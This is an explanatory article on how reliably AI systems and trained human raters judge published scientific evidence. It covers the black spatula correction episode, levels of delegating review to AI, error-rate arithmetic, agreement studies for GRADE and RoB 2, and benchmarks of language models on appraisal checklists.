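# AI systems as judges of published scientific evidence: reliability, appeal and the concentration of authority

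## What does it mean for an AI system to judge published research?

An AI judge of research is an AI system whose output people use to decide how far to trust a published finding. Peer reviewers miss some problems, so people continue to separate sound results from unsound ones for years after publication. Readers write to editors, authors issue corrections, and researchers gather all the studies on a question and rate the strength of the combined evidence. AI systems now do part of this work. They rate evidence, search papers for errors, screen thousands of papers at a time for signs of fraud, and rank or summarise findings for readers who may never open the originals.

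### A multiplication error

In September 2024 the journal Chemosphere published *From e-waste to living space*, a study of black plastic household goods by Megan Liu and Erika Schreder, of an American advocacy group, and Sicco Brandsma, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They suspected that old television and computer casings, which contain flame retardants, were ending up in spatulas and toys. They screened 203 items for bromine, an element common in flame retardants, then analysed in detail the 20 with the highest readings and found flame retardants in 17 of them.

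The error was in an example meant to put the results in context. The paper estimated that a cook using a contaminated utensil might take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one compound, BDE-209, and compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily amount unlikely to do harm. That dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 420,000 nanograms for a 60-kilogram adult, but the paper gave 42,000. The estimated intake therefore appeared to be 83% of the reference dose when it was actually about 8%, and newspapers and magazines advised readers to throw out their black spatulas.

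A person, Joe Schwarcz, noticed the slip and pointed it out in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, which he first wrote for a Montreal newspaper. The Los Angeles Times' *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all* (2024) credits him with the discovery but makes a new error, giving 85% as the contaminated share of all 203 items when the figure applies to only 20 of them. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder sent the journal a correction on 26 November, according to their organisation, Toxic-Free Future (2025), and it appeared on 15 December. *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2024) replaced the statement that intake "would approach" the reference dose with one that put it an order of magnitude lower, but kept the overall conclusion.

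Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have caught the mistake in seconds, as Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) recounts. The Black Spatula Project, named after the episode, is a volunteer effort that uses large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to find errors in papers.

The second error was harder to find than the multiplication error. In July 2025, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) published another correction, *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, explaining that they had misread the formula for converting the amount of flame retardant in the plastic into a cook's intake. The estimate fell from 34,700 nanograms to 7,900, less than 2% of the reference dose. To find that error, a reader had to go back to the earlier study that the formula came from and work out which utensils belonged in the sum. When the first correction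 came out, Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* had described the 34,700 figure as still correct. An AI system that only redid the multiplication would have accepted the same figure.

Mark Jones, an industrial chemist, wanted the journal to retract the paper, which would formally tell readers to stop relying on it. In *A Failed Quest*, he says he wrote to the editor, who passed the letter to the authors. They admitted the misread formula and proposed the second correction. Jones thought this inadequate, partly because the laboratory had sampled the grips of the utensils, which need never touch hot oil. The editor published his letter with a reply from the authors and did not retract the paper. The authors argued that they had set out to learn whether the products contained flame retardants, and that many of those they analysed did.

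### Six acts and who performs them

Schwarcz, Jones, the authors and the editor all judged the same paper, but they had different powers over it. The table separates six acts that people often treat as one when they speak of AI "checking" science.

| Act | Effect | Who can do it today |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Reports that a paper may contain an error or show signs of fraud, before anyone has confirmed it | Anyone with the paper and a suitable tool |
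| Grading | Rates by a fixed method how much confidence a body of studies deserves | Reviewers who write evidence syntheses |
| Correcting | Amends the published record and leaves the paper standing | Authors, with the editor's agreement |
| Retracting | Tells readers to stop relying on the paper | The journal's editor |
| Delisting | Removes a journal from an index on which researchers and funders rely | The owner of the index |
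| Reweighting | Changes how much a finding counts in a pooled estimate, a search result or a summary, without withdrawing it | Authors of syntheses; operators of search and summary services |

Strictly speaking, a flag comes from a machine, but Schwarcz and Jones did the human equivalent. A flag has no formal effect until someone with another of these powers acts on it.

Grading evidence is different from looking for mistakes. A set of studies may contain no errors and still deserve little confidence because the studies are small or weakly designed. The widely used GRADE method rates the certainty of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low.

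Jones and the editor could each cite a rule on retraction. Under the *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), major error is a ground for retraction, but retraction is not usually appropriate when the main findings remain reliable and a correction could deal with the problem. The decision therefore depends on what one takes the main findings to be. The 2025 revision, summarised in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, still leaves the decision to the editor.

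Chemosphere itself lost its place in the Web of Science, a major index, in December 2024. Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction* and its earlier coverage report that the publisher had already attached warnings to more than 60 of the journal's papers during an investigation into possible conflicts of interest among editors and manipulated peer review. The delisting should therefore not be attributed to the utensils paper. Delisting is the least selective of the six acts because it affects every author in the journal, including the careful ones.

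Reweighting is the least visible form of judgment. A search company can move a paper from the first page of results to the fifth without publishing a notice, and the paper's authors may never find out.

### Degrees of delegation

People can delegate any of these acts to a machine, partly or fully. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) sets out levels of such delegation, modelled on those engineers use for self-driving cars. The tool is an AI system that reads a manuscript and lists its errors. The levels concern peer review before publication, so they need some adapting to apply to published work.

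In Role 1 the AI is a tool for authors, who run it on their own draft and remain responsible for what they submit. Jayaram and colleagues think even this use makes refereeing harder, because a weak paper looks stronger once the tool has removed its obvious faults. After publication, Role 1 means authors rechecking their own papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to examine a co-written 2023 paper, after wondering for some time whether one of its calculations was right. The model found a mistake in the proof of one theorem. This use shifts little power, because authors could always correct their own work.

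In Role 2, the reviewer uses the AI as a tool but still writes and signs the review. The danger is that the AI invents a fault. The reviewer then spends time checking the AI instead of the paper or, after hiding the use of AI, defends a false criticism to save face. For published work, the person using the tool is someone writing an evidence synthesis, an editor looking into a complaint, or any expert reader. Castillo-Ramirez did this as an expert reader, checking a few dozen published papers in neighbouring areas and confirming each flag by hand.

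In Role 3 the AI writes a complete review. The AI and the human reviewers do not see each other's reviews beforehand, and the AI keeps to matters with an objective answer, such as whether a proof holds. In Role 3.5 the AI also gives a subjective verdict (a score or a recommendation to accept). In both roles a person still decides, but their job becomes that of an area chair, the conference official who reads the reviews and rules on them. At the extreme, AI would write every review the chair reads.

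For published research, a Role 3 judge would report a study's errors alongside a human rater, and an editor or the lead author of a synthesis would settle any differences between the two reports. A Role 3.5 judge would propose that the certainty of evidence is "low", or that the journal should retract the paper. The difference between these roles is larger than the numbering suggests. After Schwarcz did the multiplication, nobody disputed that 7,000 times 60 is 420,000, but Jones and the authors still disagreed about whether the paper could stand. A machine's recommendation on that question would favor one view of what the paper was for.

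Role 4 removes the human decision. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a repository, "AIrXiv", in which an AI agent vets every paper, considers the authors' rebuttals over several rounds and gives those that pass a high confidence rating. They also warn that AI reviewers might share much the same central views and so dampen debate. For published work, the equivalent would be an index that delists journals based on a model's score, or a search engine that demotes papers a model rates poorly, without human approval. Jayaram and colleagues place current systems, including their own, in Roles 1 and 2.

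The translation is imperfect. Judging published papers calls for more caution, because a retraction stays with a paper for good and also affects those who have built on it, whereas an author whose manuscript a conference rejects can send it elsewhere. The ladder also has no level for people who judge papers uninvited. Editors invite peer reviewers, but anyone can run a model over the published literature. Nature reported that YesNoError, a project funded by its own cryptocurrency, had checked more than 37,000 papers within two months and showed flags on a public website, many of them before any human had verified them. The Black Spatula Project instead approached authors privately.

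### Counting a judge's mistakes

How much to delegate to an AI judge depends partly on how often it is wrong, and it can be wrong in more than one way. In an invented example, the judge reads 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain a serious error.

| | Faulty papers | Sound papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of papers in the collection that have the fault (here 10%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of faulty papers that the judge flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of sound papers that it correctly leaves unflagged (810 out of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 out of 170, or 47%). Despite its high recall and specificity, the judge therefore flags more sound papers than faulty ones, 90 compared with 80. Accuracy,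 the share of all papers the judge gets right, doesn't show this problem. It is 89% here, and a judge that never flagged anything would score 90%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, so a precision figure means little unless one knows what collection of papers it came from. If the same judge, with the same recall and specificity, checks 1,000 papers of which 10 are faulty, it flags 8 of the faulty papers and 99 of the 990 sound ones, and its precision drops to about 7%. In a collection of papers that readers have already complained about, half of them faulty, its precision rises to 89%.

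Higher recall usually means more complaints for a person to check. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance per reading of finding a critical error. Ten readings should turn up about one such error, but a person would have to sift through about 100 complaints to find it.

In Castillo-Ramirez's small trial, the AI flagged a mistake in five papers and all five mistakes were real, a precision of 100%. Its recall is unknown because nobody has established how many errors remain in the papers it passed. Five flags is also a small sample. If each flag had only a 60% chance of being right, all five would still be right about one time in 13.

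All these measures require knowing which papers are faulty. When people grade evidence, there is often no known correct answer, so researchers measure how well two raters agree, usually with kappa. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Say two raters sort 100 papers into "trustworthy" and "doubtful" and agree on 80. Each has called 80 papers trustworthy and 20 doubtful. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said "trustworthy" for about 64 papers (0.8 × 0.8) and "doubtful" for about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), which already makes 68 agreements. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

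kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each rater had split the papers evenly, chance would have produced only 50 agreements, and the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.6.

In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Jayaram and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on 23% of the decisions, compared with the 35% expected from random selection at the same acceptance rate, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. Disagreement fell to 16% when borderline papers were excluded. The result is still a fair argument for considering automation, because the human standard a machine has to meet is lower than many authors believe. But high agreement doesn't show that judgments are correct, because two AI judges that make the same mistakes on the same papers, a pattern known as correlated errors, will also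 have a high kappa.

### Accuracy and authority

An AI model may do well on all of these measures and still have no power. A model could have spotted the spatula error in seconds, but the paper would have stayed unchanged until its authors wrote a correction and an editor published it.

AI tools can also gain power over decisions without any announcement. According to *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* by Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science, its in-house editors assess journals against 24 quality criteria, while rival databases rely mainly on algorithms. Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* reports that since 2023, AI-supported tools have helped to choose which journals those editors re-evaluate first. The editors still make every decision, but the tools influence which decisions reach them. About 85% of the journals that Clarivate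 puts on hold are eventually delisted. This rate is weak evidence of how well the tools work, because Clarivate puts a journal on hold only after an initial review has found the concerns valid, and the rate excludes any bad journals that the tools ranked too low for anyone to look at.

An editor who approves every machine recommendation without reading it has also arrived at Role 4, even if the written policy calls the arrangement something else. The AI system then has delegated epistemic authority, meaning that people or institutions have given it the power to settle what others should believe. Evidence that the system is accurate may be a good reason to give it that power, but a system can be more accurate than the people who consult it without anyone having given it the power to decide.

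## How consistent are people when they grade evidence by a fixed method?

Researchers usually test whether an AI judge grades evidence well by comparing its ratings with those of trained people. The value of this comparison depends on how closely trained people agree with one another and whether their ratings predict anything. Medical researchers have studied both questions for GRADE, a method used for whole bodies of evidence, and have measured agreement on RoB 2, which is used for single trials.

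### From studies to a grade

GRADE began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people unhappy with health care's existing grading systems. More than 120 organisations now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. Raters grade the evidence for each outcome separately, so they may rate the evidence that a drug prevents strokes "high" and the evidence on bleeding "low". The rating is how certain they are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range, for example that the drug prevents at least 10 strokes per 1,000 patients.

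Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high because treatment is assigned at random. Evidence from observational studies starts at low because treatment depends on patients' choices, doctors' choices or circumstances, so the groups may differ from the outset. The rater then considers eight reasons for changing the rating.

| Reason | Direction | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|---|
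| Risk of bias | Lower | Flaws in design or conduct that may have distorted the results |
| Inconsistency | Lower | Results that differ between studies without a good explanation |
| Indirectness | Lower | Patients, treatments or outcomes unlike those in the question |
| Imprecision | Lower | A range of plausible effects too wide to settle the question |
| Publication bias | Lower | Signs that studies with unwelcome results never appeared |
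| Large effect | Raise | An effect that other differences between the groups could hardly explain |
| Dose-response gradient | Raise | An effect that grows with the dose |
| Opposing bias | Raise | Remaining biases that would have hidden the effect, not produced it |

Each reason to raise or lower a rating usually moves it by one level and sometimes by two, and the final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. The three reasons to raise a rating apply mainly to observational studies and rarely to randomised ones, as Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*.

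Some of the rules set numerical thresholds. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a series that sets out a simplified version of the method, suggests that reviewers consider raising a rating by one level when a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels when it changes the risk more than fivefold. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which is enough for one level. The paper also warns that dose-response gradients can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The simplified version leaves out opposing bias as a reason to raise a rating.

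Certainty is separate from the strength of a recommendation. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) has panels call a recommendation strong or weak after considering the quality of the evidence and the balance of good and bad consequences. A panel can be highly certain that a drug shortens a cold by half a day and still recommend it only weakly, because many patients would not accept the side effects for such a small benefit.

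### Judging a single trial

Before raters can decide whether risk of bias should lower the grade of a whole body of evidence, they have to assess each trial in it. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews (studies that gather all the research on a question by a stated method), developed RoB 2 for this job. *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the tool, divides the sources of bias into five domains:

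- the randomisation process, including whether staff could foresee which group the next patient would join;
- deviations from the intended interventions, such as extra care for one group;
- missing outcome data;
- measurement of the outcome;
- selection of the reported result from several that the researchers could have reported.

In each domain, the rater answers a series of "signalling questions" about the trial with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. One question in *Aula 3 Ferramenta RoB 2.0* (Secretaria de Saúde do DF, 2022), teaching material from the health department of Brazil's Federal District, is whether participants were aware of their assigned intervention. An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk for the domain. The proposed overall judgment is the least favourable of the five domain judgments. *Assessing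 risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) allows raters to override the proposed domain or overall judgment if they justify the change in writing.

The judgment applies to a single result, not to the whole trial. A doctor who knows which patients received the new drug may rate their pain as milder, but this will hardly affect a count of deaths.

### Two careful raters, two grades

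An invented case shows how much the rules leave to a rater's judgement. Eight randomised trials compare a home exercise programme with usual care for people over 70. The pooled results show that 40 fewer people per 1,000 have an injurious fall each year with the programme, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 20 to 60. Two raters start with a grade of high. Both regard 10 per 1,000 as the smallest benefit worth having. The whole interval lies above that, so neither lowers the grade for imprecision. The trials agree with one another, they enrolled the kind of people the question concerns, and nothing suggests that other trials are missing.

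Both raters also find a high risk of bias in the same five trials, where participants knew which group they were in and reported their own falls. Those five trials carry 60% of the weight in the pooled estimate. The guidance tells raters to lower the grade if high-risk trials dominate the evidence, and Guyatt and colleagues offer two possible cut-offs for "dominate", at least 55% of the weight or more than 65%.

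Rater A chooses a threshold of 55%. By that threshold the high-risk trials dominate, and because their likely bias would exaggerate the benefit, Rater A lowers the grade to moderate. Rater B chooses 65%, so the high-risk trials do not dominate, and Rater B compares their results with those of the low-risk trials. The high-risk trials show 41 fewer people with falls per 1,000, and the low-risk trials show 38 fewer. Rater B concludes that the flaws did little harm and leaves the grade at high. Both raters have read the same papers correctly and followed the same guidance.

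Raters can split in the same way over imprecision. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. A rater who considers 10 deaths per 1,000 the smallest important difference lowers the grade because the interval extends below 10, while a rater who sets the threshold at 5 does not. The choice of threshold depends on what patients value, so reading the trials more closely would not settle it.

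Reviewers also differ over how many faults put a single study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three faulty items respectively. They regard three as questionable but doubt that anyone can settle the choice between one and two, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias.

### How often trained raters agree

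The most favourable result for GRADE comes from Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013). After two training exercises, 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the students' score rose from 0.31 for impressions to 0.66 with GRADE, and the experts' score rose from 0.27 to 0.72. The experts' impressions were no more reliable than the students'.

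Those figures are for two raters. Reliability rose to between 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters and to between 0.79 and 0.84 with four. This rise is about what we would expect if each coefficient described the average of several people's ratings. If so, the figure for one person working alone would be only about 0.5 to 0.55. Pairs who discussed the evidence and submitted a consensus rating were no more reliable than individuals. The sample was small, at 16 outcomes, and several of the researchers had helped develop GRADE.

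In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), thirteen professional reviewers graded 160 summaries of evidence, two people to each summary, using the version of GRADE that American government-funded review centres follow. Their agreement was 0.56 on an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers had done a calibration exercise, and the summaries came with the risk-of-bias ratings already filled in, which removed one large source of disagreement.

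When raters have to supply the risk-of-bias judgments themselves, they agree much less. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four experienced raters apply RoB 2 to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Kappa for the overall judgment was 0.16, not far above chance. Agreement was best on the randomisation process, at 0.45. On deviations from the intended interventions, kappa was 0.04 in trials assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and 0.21 in those assessed for the effect of adhering to it. The remaining domains fell between 0.22 and 0.30. The rule that the worst domain decides the overall judgment may help explain the low overall agreement, since two raters who agree on four domains can still reach different overall judgments because of the fifth.

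These raters followed the official guidance without any calibration exercise, according to an early report on the first 30 trials by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*. Two years later, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of preparation in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*. Four raters assessed 80 results from 16 trials in a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a first exercise on five trials, their overall kappa was −0.15, worse than chance. They then wrote instructions specific to the review on how to answer each signalling question. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other eleven, and the time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

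The improvement took about 40 hours of calibration and writing, and the instructions fit only that review. With so few trials and no comparison group, the effect of the instructions is also hard to separate from that of practice. Still, work on the older Cochrane tool also suggests that explicit instructions help raters agree. The raters in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* obtained higher kappas than most earlier studies and gave their predefined decision rules as one likely reason. A protocol by the same team, *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, adds intensive training as another possible reason, as a hypothesis to test. Cochrane now suggests that review teams rate results from about three trials and discuss them before starting the full assessment.

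Other methodologists would rather simplify the questions. Guyatt and colleagues partly blame RoB 2's problems on its complicated algorithms and new terminology. They favour ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool with six core items, but concede that experience with it is limited.

How well raters agree also depends on what they are judging. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the ratings that different reviews had given to the same 70 or so trials using the older tool. Kappa was 0.82 for whether the researchers had concealed the order of allocation, and −0.04 for the blinding of participants and staff. Raters can judge concealment largely by finding a description of the procedure in the paper, but they can read the same description of an unblinded trial and disagree about whether the lack of blinding mattered.

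### Do high grades predict findings that last?

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong, so Gartlehner and colleagues also tested whether the grades predict how stable an estimate will be as new studies appear. They used stability as a substitute for accuracy because the true effect of a treatment is rarely known. If a high grade means that an estimate is close to the truth, later studies should not change it much.

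The researchers began with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane authors had graded high, each containing more than eight randomised trials. They made the 160 summaries by taking the earliest published trials from each body (the first four, for example, and then the first six). The reviewers graded each summary without knowing what the full evidence showed. An estimate counted as stable if its size stayed similar to the final estimate's and its statistical significance did not change. The researchers applied three definitions of "similar".

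In an earlier survey, 208 producers and users of reviews had expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to stay stable. Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. Respondents had expected no more than a third of estimates with the lowest grade to stay stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition. Only estimates with the moderate grade were as stable as expected.

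The researchers also calculated a C index, which is the probability that an estimate that stayed stable had a better grade than one that changed, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, so readers could not reliably use them to predict which particular findings would hold up.

This is a poor result, and the researchers had no obvious motive to find it, since Gartlehner and colleagues include two members of the GRADE Working Group and three people who helped write the guidance under test. But the design makes the result hard to generalise. The sample included only bodies of evidence that eventually reached a high grade. It therefore excluded treatments whose early promise collapsed and left reviewers unsure, which probably made the low grades look too pessimistic. The final estimate also included the early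 trials, which makes the early and final estimates more alike. And because all the studies were randomised, the test did not cover GRADE's largest single step, the two-level gap between randomised and observational evidence.

Stability is also an imperfect stand-in for truth. If every trial of a treatment shares the same bias, the estimate can stay stable for decades and be wrong throughout. Part of the mismatch also came from what readers expected of the labels. When the researchers went back and picked the expectations closest to their data, the grades fitted satisfactorily under two of the three definitions.

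### Is visible disagreement enough?

Defenders of structured grading can reply that its main purpose is transparency rather than agreement. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* accepts that every step of GRADE requires judgment and claims that the method opens those judgments to scrutiny and debate. Cochrane requires its authors to justify and document every rating. On this view, the method worked for the two raters of the exercise trials, because a reader who wonders why one of them wrote "moderate" can find the 55% cut-off and object to it. A reader could not do that if two experts had merely called the evidence "fairly convincing" and "very convincing".

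The cannabis review gives this defence some support, because the raters used their early disagreements to write better instructions. Mustafa and colleagues' results suggest that the defence understates the benefits of GRADE, since the structure reduced disagreement in their study as well as exposing it.

Some of the disagreement, however, has nothing to do with the evidence. Minozzi and colleagues traced their raters' difficulties partly to unfamiliar terms, the wording of the signalling questions and poor knowledge of the medical subject. When two people disagree because one misunderstood a question, a written record may help the review team find the mistake, but it gives readers no reason to trust the trial more or less.

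Two raters commonly settle their differences and report a single grade, so readers cannot tell whether a "moderate" was unanimous or a compromise. Reviewers also do not always follow the method they name. Minozzi (2022) found that many published reviews had applied RoB 2 once to a whole study, although the guidance requires a judgment for each outcome, and that weaker reviews were more likely to do so.

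The expectations in Gartlehner's survey suggest that reviewers and readers attach definite odds to the labels, whatever the footnotes say. The defence therefore works for someone who reads the reasons in the evidence table, but does little for a doctor, a journalist or a piece of software that receives only the word "moderate".

### What a machine's score against human ratings can mean

An automated GRADE tool that matches published ratings also reproduces any mistakes and arbitrary choices in them. Suppose that each outcome had one correct grade and that published grades were correct 75% of the time. A tool that was always correct would agree with the published grades only 75% of the time, while a tool that had learned the raters' habits, including their errors, could score higher. The exercise trials have no single correct grade, so whether a tool's answer of "high" counted as correct would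 depend on which rater's grade was used as the reference.

Automation could save time, since a single RoB 2 assessment takes an expert about half an hour. As with the NeurIPS committees, low human agreement also lowers the standard a machine has to meet, but it makes meeting that standard weaker evidence of quality. A machine's kappa of 0.4 against one human rater would look excellent beside the 0.16 of the 2020 study but ordinary beside the 0.42 that the cannabis team reached with its own instructions. A fair comparison would be with people who rated the same studies under the same instructions and were scored on the same statistic.

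The choice of statistic matters because the same rate of agreement can give different kappas, as in the earlier example of 100 papers. In the physiotherapy comparison, different reviews gave the same rating two-thirds of the time on both selective reporting and "other sources of bias", but kappa was 0.45 for one and 0.31 for the other.

Researchers would also learn more by keeping several independent human ratings than by using a single consensus. When the raters are split, an AI system that differs from one of them may just have applied another defensible cut-off, but researchers should review any case where it differs from four raters who all agree.

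A machine can easily be more consistent than people, but this consistency can mislead. If a developer fixes the cut-off for high-risk trials at 55%, every review with the same facts gets the same grade, and the disagreement between the two raters disappears. This does not show that 55% is the right cut-off. The developer has chosen it for everyone, and unless the output states it, readers will not know that there was a choice.

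Agreement with human graders doesn't show that a machine can tell which findings will last, because human grades predict this barely better than chance. A more direct test would repeat Gartlehner and colleagues' design. The machine would grade the evidence available at some past date, and researchers would check its grades against the trials that followed. For a language model, those trials would have to be published after its training data ends, because otherwise the data may already include the results it is supposed to predict.

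## Can AI systems grade evidence as well as trained reviewers?

In most published tests, AI systems agree with trained reviewers less often than trained reviewers agree with one another. They do best at tasks that mainly require finding a statement in a paper, and worst at judging how much a flaw matters. Most of the tests used models that developers have since replaced, and almost none covers a complete GRADE rating.

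### Three ways to automate a grade

Some AI systems learn to grade evidence from grades that people have already given. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, EvidenceGRADEr, trained on 13,440 bodies of evidence that Cochrane authors had graded. It predicts the grade and the reasons for lowering it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.5 on the four GRADE levels and 0.74 when the researchers merged them into two. It detected risk of bias (0.78) and imprecision (0.75) much better than inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias (0.3 to 0.4), largely because Cochrane authors cite those three less often, which left the model few examples to learn from.

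Readers can see which reasons EvidenceGRADEr predicts but not how it arrived at them, because a neural network has no written rules to consult. Its inputs included the abstracts and conclusions of the reviews, which reviewers write after judging the evidence, so it may have partly learned how they write about evidence they distrust.

A program can instead apply explicit rules. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, which uses an adapted version of GRADE. For example, it judges imprecision by the number of participants, and inconsistency by I², the share of the variation between study results that chance does not explain. On 115 Cochrane reviews, URSE gave the same grade as the human raters 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its separate parts were more accurate, at 97% for imprecision, 90% for inconsistency, 98% for the quality of the review's methods and 73%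 for risk of bias. If the errors were independent and any one of them made the final grade wrong, the overall accuracy would be the product of these four figures, about 62%, which is close to what URSE achieved.

A reader who disputes a grade from URSE can find the rule that produced it, but the rule may be crude. For example, a count of participants does not show whether the range of plausible effects crosses the threshold that matters to patients.

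The GRADE Working Group has also chosen rules for its official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) lists seven principles for the tool: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, the use of decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement. The team wrote rules for each reason to change a rating, GRADE experts validated them, and a first version is online. Generative AI features are planned only for after the launch. When the article appeared, the team was still evaluating the rules and the interface and had not sought the Working Group's formal approval.

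The easiest method is to give a language model a study and a checklist and ask for ratings. The model justifies each answer in writing, often with a quotation. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for RoB 2 that shows reviewers the passages behind the model's preliminary answers so that they can correct the answers.

A quotation makes an answer easier to check but does not show that the answer is based on it. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the passages that ten models cited with those that human raters had cited for the same judgments. In 32% to 48% of all cases, depending on the model, the model gave the right risk label but cited a passage that did not match the raters' choice. Some of those passages may have been just as good, since the test required close overlap with the human choice. A clearer failure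 is that even when the models cited the right passage, they drew the wrong conclusion from it 19% to 40% of the time.

### Checklists for reviews and trials

*Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on three checklists. PRISMA covers whether a systematic review reports what it should, AMSTAR covers how rigorous its methods were, and PRECIS-2 covers how closely a trial resembles ordinary care. The models rated 112 reviews with PRISMA and AMSTAR, and 56 trials with PRECIS-2. Two people had already rated each paper and reached a consensus.

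| Checklist | Models against the consensus | One human rater against the consensus | The two human raters against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 63–70% | 89% | 91% |
| AMSTAR | 53–74% | 89% | 88% |
| PRECIS-2 | 38–55% | 75% | 57% |

Comparing a model with one human rater favours the human, because that rater helped to make the consensus. On PRECIS-2, the two human raters agreed with each other only 57% of the time, and the best model, GPT-3.5, scored 55%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.29 for the two raters and 0.04 for GPT-3.5. Most trials in the sample were of one kind, so a model that leaned towards that rating would often be right by chance.

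The models were more useful when paired with a human rater. One human rater and Claude 2 agreed on 65% of PRISMA items, and 96% of those shared answers matched the consensus. A second person would then have to rate only the remaining 35%. On PRECIS-2, the human and the model disagreed on more than 70% of items, so pairing them would save the second person little work.

Later tests on similar checklists give mixed results. Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*, had four chatbots assess 20 reviews with ROBIS, which rates the risk of bias in a review, and AMSTAR 2, the successor to AMSTAR. Gemini did best, matching the experts on 58% of ROBIS judgments and 70% of AMSTAR 2 judgments, and some of the chatbots were too lenient. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* is more favourable, reporting close agreement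 between human ratings and those of two models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, across four tools. Agreement was closest on the two tools with well-defined criteria. The paper uses its own index of agreement, so its figures are hard to compare with the others.

A model can also score well while making nearly all its mistakes in one direction. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-Max on 120 reviews and found a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%. A "positive" in their study is an item that the review did report, so an editor looking for omissions would find that the model caught only about half of them and passed the rest as present.

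Qwen3-Max missed every omission on 14 items. For example, human raters found that 68 reviews had not properly reported which outcomes they collected data on, and the model passed all 68. But it caught 73 of the 76 reviews that did not say how they had assessed the certainty of evidence. Vocabulary probably explains the difference, since a review that never assessed certainty is unlikely to contain the usual words for it, while every review mentions outcomes, whether or not it defines them.

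Kataoka and colleagues suggest high-sensitivity models for a first screening. Such models would suit an editor who wants to spare authors false complaints, but not one who wants to find gaps. GPT-5 would find more gaps. It had a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7% on a smaller set of ten reviews.

### Risk of bias in trials

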